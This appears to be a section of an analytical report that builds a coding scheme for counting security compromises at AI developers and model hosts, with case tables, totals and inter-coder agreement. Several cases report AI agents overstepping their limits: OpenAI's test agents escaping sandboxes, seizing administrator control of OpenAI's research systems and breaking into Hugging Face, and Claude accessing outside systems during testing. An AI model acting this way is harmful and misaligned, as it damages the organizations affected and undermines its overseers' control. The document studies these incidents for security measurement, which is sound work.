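| Population | Narrow: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Wide: those four and any other company that trains, hosts or runs AI models for customers |
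| Observation period | January 1, 2023, to October 31, 2026 |
| Date | The first day of unauthorized control or, if nobody has published it, the latest day it could have been |
| Merging | Break-ins at different victims are separate compromises. Break-ins by one actor at one victim are a single compromise if they overlap in time, or if the later one used something taken in the earlier one |
| Evidence standard | Disclosed: the victim, a government or a major news outlet has described the event in enough detail to assign a stage |
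| Revision | New evidence can change any entry, but the old version stays on file with its date |

A separate list covers leaks by people who had received the weights, as with LLaMA and Mistral, and unauthorized use of a restricted model, as with Mythos Preview.

The narrow population is the four labs named in the Manifold market described earlier. Four firms observed for three years and ten months make about 15.3 firm-years. Fixing the list in advance stops an analyst from adding a company just because hackers got into it. Nobody has a full list of the wide population, the companies that host or run AI models, and most of them come to an analyst's attention only after a breach. An analyst can count the known cases in this population but can't calculate a rate, because the number of firm-years is unknown.

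### What existing coding schemes do differently

VERIS is a common vocabulary that security teams already use to record incidents, and Verizon uses it for its yearly breach report. It gives each entry one of four statuses: confirmed, suspected, near miss or false positive. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* explains how that government uses them. An incident stays "suspected" if the state's cyber security unit can't determine otherwise from the information it has. Even a confirmed incident can become a false positive if further investigation finds that nothing happened. The revision rule in the table works the same way. Keeping the old versions also lets readers see how often early reports were wrong.

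VERIS classifies incidents by what happened to the information, whereas the four stages describe how far the intruder got. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes* defines a loss of confidentiality as somebody actually seeing or receiving the data, so data that was merely at risk doesn't count. In July 2024, for instance, an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations unencrypted (Fortune, 2024). Unless somebody used that flaw to read a conversation, it was neither a loss of confidentiality nor a foothold.

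An entry may also need more than one date. VERIS has separate dates for the first compromise, the first theft of data, the victim's discovery and the containment of the incident. A list of public cases also needs the date of disclosure.

Schemes differ most on whether to merge related incidents. MITRE can put months of attacks on different companies in a single campaign entry. OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite*, an addition to a standard format for sharing threat information, keeps incidents separate and links them. A link can be labeled "led-to" or "duplicate-of" to show how two incidents are related, and a campaign can link to several incidents. Links are better for a public list because it is easier to combine linked entries than to split merged ones.

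Of the compromises below, only the one at Microsoft seems likely to qualify for inclusion in DCID, the dataset of hacking between rival states.

### OpenAI's forum and Microsoft's email

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. Executives told the staff and the board that April but decided not to tell the public, which learned of the break-in from the New York Times in July 2024. According to NDTV, two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

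The OpenAI breach counts only as a foothold. Nobody has published the date it began, so its date under the rule is April 2023, the latest it could have begun. The Indian Express reports that the hacker took details about GPT-4, while OpenAI says he saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both could be true, and the breach would be a foothold in either case. According to Verdict, executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No public account names him, so the case counts as disclosed but not attributed.

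Microsoft announced its break-in much sooner. In January 2024, it said that a hacking group it linked to the Russian state had been in its corporate email since late November 2023 and had read accounts including those of some senior leaders. In March, it said the group had used information from those emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems.

Under the merging rule, the two announcements describe one compromise, because the group used information it took from the emails in the later intrusions. An analyst who counted by announcement could easily record two. The compromise is dated 2023, although the public learned of it in 2024. Its stage is recorded as foothold because neither announcement describes access to systems that train or store AI models.

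Microsoft belongs in the wide population. It sold access to OpenAI's models and ran them in its datacenters, but in 2023 it had not released a model of its own that was among the most capable. A reasonable coder might still put it in the narrow population, because an intruder at the company that runs a developer's models could get closer to the weights than one in the developer's own sales department.

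### Suppliers

Break-ins that involve a supplier test the victim field, because it can be hard to tell whose system the intruder controlled.

In November 2025, OpenAI told customers that an attacker had got into Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer platform, and had copied the platform's users' names, email addresses and some other details. The attacker controlled Mixpanel's systems but, as far as anyone has said, none of OpenAI's accounts. Mixpanel is therefore the victim, and OpenAI doesn't reach any stage, even though the data concerned its customers.

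The October 2026 break-in at Anthropic also went through a supplier's software, but the definition gives a different result. The intruder was Cathedral, a start-up founded that year by former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* (2026) reports that the break-in exposed Slack messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the start-up did not get users' conversations with Claude. The systems and accounts were Anthropic's own or rented by it, so Anthropic is the victim and the stage is foothold.

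That month's two break-ins at Fireworks, the AI infrastructure company, count as two compromises because no public account shows that one group carried out both. They would count as one if it emerged that the group behind the first had used the login secrets it stole to carry out the second.

### Hackers with a bounty

Cathedral was taking part in a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its security. If Anthropic had agreed to this access in advance, Cathedral was not an intruder. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. A company might do that even after a test it had invited, so this doesn't show whether Anthropic had agreed to the access.

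The evidence is better for a similar case at OpenAI. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, starting from OpenAI's public community forum. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid them $6,500 for a flaw in its login system but nothing for the forum break-in, which its bounty program didn't cover. The forum break-in was therefore unauthorized, so the case counts as a compromise even though the researchers meant no harm and OpenAI thanked them.

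The researchers got from the forum to OpenAI's main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. Plumb says in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026) that the researchers proposed one harmless change there and stopped without reading the code. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights, so this isn't weight access. It is research-network access if the repository counts as a system on which the company "builds" models. It probably shouldn't, because nobody can train or run a model on a repository alone. A coder who knew that the repository could start training jobs automatically might reasonably disagree.

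The choice between counting intruders and counting lost data also changes which cases qualify. An analyst who counts footholds at OpenAI includes Hacktron but not Mixpanel, while one who counts confirmed losses of OpenAI's data includes Mixpanel and might leave out Hacktron.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards when they left the test environment and looked for the answers at Hugging Face.

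The consequences for Hugging Face were serious. The agents, copies of the models acting on their own, ran code on 41 production machines between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, adds that they enrolled 181 devices in the company's network and could change part of its source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets of test solutions.

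In a technical report that August, OpenAI also said that agents had taken administrator control of a software service in its own research environment on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 9, agents had again taken control of systems outside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. On July 19, they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster.

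OpenAI counts as a victim of its own software, even though it started the tests and nobody attacked it from outside. The agents had permission to use their sandboxes but not to run the systems around them. The same rule applied earlier to employees, who as insiders do nothing wrong until they exceed their permissions. OpenAI also had to do much of what it would have done after a break-in by strangers. The entry should still record that the agents were OpenAI's own, so that an analyst who wants to know how well OpenAI keeps out spies can exclude the entry.

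The events of July are therefore two compromises in one campaign, one of OpenAI and one of Hugging Face. The June episode at OpenAI is a third, because OpenAI had shut the agents out before they found a different way through in July. Counting it separately is open to challenge, because OpenAI says that some of the agents involved in July had been trained while the June weakness was open, and a coder could treat what they learned as "something taken in the earlier one". The July activity at OpenAI counts as one compromise because the break-ins overlapped and agents on July 19 used key material that earlier agents had left behind. This count treats the agents as a single actor, although they were based on more than one model and worked on separate tests.

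Both compromises at OpenAI reach research-network access, because the agents controlled systems that the company used to train and test models. Weight access is unconfirmed. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator control and access to login tokens for other services, but does not mention them reading or copying weights. It later moved the weights of the model family involved into restricted storage, which could have been a precaution or could mean that the weights had been accessible to the agents. Since weight access requires only the ability to open the files, a full account of the agents' permissions could move the entry up a stage.

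Hugging Face belongs in the wide population because a developer that stores private weights with a host depends on the host's security. It doesn't belong in the narrow one, since it mainly hosts other people's models and none of its own is among the most capable. The compromise counts as a foothold, though it is a borderline case. The agents controlled production systems at a company whose business is storing models, but no source confirms that they reached the places where it stores them.

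### Other companies the agents reached

The agents also used a customer's program running on the cloud platform Modal. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, counts Modal as breached. According to Thubron, Modal's technology chief says that the company itself was not hacked and that the weakness was in the customer's code. The customer rented the system that the agents controlled, so the customer belongs in the victim field, which supports Modal's view. The agents used accounts at four outside services during the attack on Hugging Face. They only read from two of the accounts.

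CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) describes three occasions on which Claude got into outside organizations' systems. Anthropic was the source of these break-ins, not the victim, so none of them counts as a compromise of Anthropic. OpenAI's case differs because its agents also took over OpenAI's own systems.

### How the Hugging Face entry changed

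The Hugging Face case also shows why old versions of an entry are worth keeping. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an AI agent framework had got in. A careful coder would have recorded one compromise that day, with Hugging Face as the victim and the actor unknown. A day later, OpenAI's statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, identified the actor and added OpenAI itself as a second victim. The August report added the June compromise.

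The count went from one to three in under six weeks, although nothing new had happened. If the lists were undated, someone comparing the July 20 list with the August 31 list would see a threefold increase.

### The cases by furthest stage

The next table orders the cases by the furthest stage a source confirms. "Both" means the victim belongs to both populations.

| Case | First control | Furthest stage confirmed | Population | Where reasonable coders could differ |
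|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own agents (June) | June 26, 2026 | Research-network access | Both | Can a company's own agents be intruders? Is this the same compromise as July's? |
| OpenAI, its own agents (July) | July 9, 2026 | Research-network access | Both | The same questions, and whether the agents could have read weights |
| Fireworks, second break-in | October 2026 | Research-network access | Wide | Do its development machines hold models? Was it the same group as before? |
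| OpenAI, internal forum | By April 2023 | Foothold | Both | None obvious |
| Microsoft, corporate email | November 2023 | Foothold | Wide | Does Microsoft belong in the narrow population, or in neither? |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Foothold | Wide | Did the agents reach systems that store models? |
| OpenAI, Hacktron | July 2026 | Foothold | Both | Did the bounty program amount to permission? Is the code repository part of the research network? |
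| Anthropic, Cathedral | October 2026 | Foothold | Both | Did the bounty program amount to permission? |
| Fireworks, first break-in | October 2026 | Foothold | Wide | Was it the same group as later? |
| OpenAI customer data at Mixpanel | November 2025 | None | Both | Is a supplier's copy of the data part of OpenAI's systems? |
| OpenAI, agent in a training run | September 20, 2026 | None | Both | Is leaving the sandbox enough? |
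| OpenAI, hidden recorder | October 2026 | None | Both | Is a device plugged into the company's equipment a foothold? |
| Google, stolen documents | Arrest in March 2024 | None | Both | Should theft by an employee count without a foothold? |

On September 20, 2026, according to California's complaint against OpenAI, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. That is a containment failure, but the complaint, as reported, doesn't allege that the agent took over any account or system.

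The recorder was part of the spying case described earlier, in which prosecutors have yet to prove their charges. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟* reports that somebody had plugged it into a USB port behind a television, and that OpenAI has no indication so far that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. If the port only supplied power, the recorder didn't control anything.

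A former Google employee stole thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. This is the only case here with a criminal conviction, and the theft may have done more damage than several of the footholds. It reaches no stage and belongs on the list of thefts of techniques, because he took documents rather than model weights and no account describes him taking control of a system he wasn't entitled to use.

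### The totals

| What the analyst counts | Narrow population | Wide population |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises that reached at least a foothold | 5 | 9 |
| The same, leaving out security researchers and the victim's own agents | 1 | 5 |
| Campaigns that gained at least one foothold | 4 | 7 |
| Compromises that reached at least the research network | 2 | 3 |
| The same, leaving out the victim's own agents | 0 | 1 |
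| Confirmed weight access or weight exfiltration | 0 | 0 |
| Weights that escaped by any route, including leaks by recipients | 1 | 2 |

The last row adds LLaMA to the narrow population and both LLaMA and Mistral to the wide one.

Someone could therefore support a headline count anywhere from zero to nine. The narrow totals depend especially on who the intruder was. Of the five footholds at the four developers, security researchers gained two and OpenAI's own agents gained two. The 2023 forum break-in is the only one by an outsider who was neither seeking a bounty nor working for a security company.

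The two populations also include different kinds of companies. In the wide column, most of the footholds gained by uninvited outsiders were at companies that host or run models for others. If those companies hold copies of a developer's weights, a count that covers only developers will miss part of the risk to developers.

### How far two coders would agree

The definition is supposed to make two analysts count alike, and the way to test this is to have both code every case separately before they compare answers. The share of cases on which they agree is easy to calculate but flatters them, since two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

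κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Ten cases in this section involve the four developers, counting Claude's break-ins at outside organizations as one. Under the coding above, five of them are footholds. A second coder who accepted every rule but regarded a bounty program as permission would reject Hacktron and Cathedral and find three. The two coders would agree on eight of the ten cases. By chance, they would both say yes 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3) and both say no 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7), for a total of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

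The two coders agree on 80% of the cases, but one counts five compromises and the other counts three. With so few cases, a single unclear word in the definition can change the total by 40%. A kappa from other incidents, such as attacks between rival states, wouldn't show how well this definition works, because agreement depends on how many of the cases are borderline.

A third coder might also decide that a company can't be the victim of its own agents, which would leave only the forum. A fourth might read the definition broadly in every case and add Mixpanel, the September agent and the recorder to the original five, for a total of eight. Over 15.3 firm-years, these totals give rates from 0.07 to 0.52 public compromises per firm-year. The definition should first be revised to specify what counts as permission in a bounty program and whether a developer's own agents are intruders, since the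 answers determine whether four of the five footholds count.

### Why these totals are not rates of compromise

These figures count public cases and do not estimate how often AI developers suffer a compromise. The list contains prominent cases, and a systematic search would probably add others, particularly at suppliers.

The mix of cases also depends on how each one became public. Hacktron and Cathedral are security companies that benefit from publicity, so break-ins like theirs are far more likely to reach the news than a spy's. The agents' break-in at OpenAI in June became public in a report about the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had never reached another company, OpenAI might not have disclosed the break-in. The forum break-in stayed secret for more than a year because executives chose not to announce it.

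California's complaint against OpenAI gives a rough indication of how much remains unpublished. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that is right, at most about a third were public. The claim is untested in court, and these incidents need not be successful attacks, so dividing the totals above by a third would not give a reliable estimate of the true number. The public share could be much lower for break-ins by outsiders, which a company may be more reluctant to admit.

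The dates are just as easy to misread. Seven of the nine compromises in the wide population began in 2026, two in 2023 and none in 2024 or 2025. Some of the increase may be real, because AI models carried out three of the seven and helped with a fourth. But earlier break-ins may not have become public yet. The one at OpenAI's forum took about 15 months to become public, and with the same delay, a break-in from September 2025 would still be secret.
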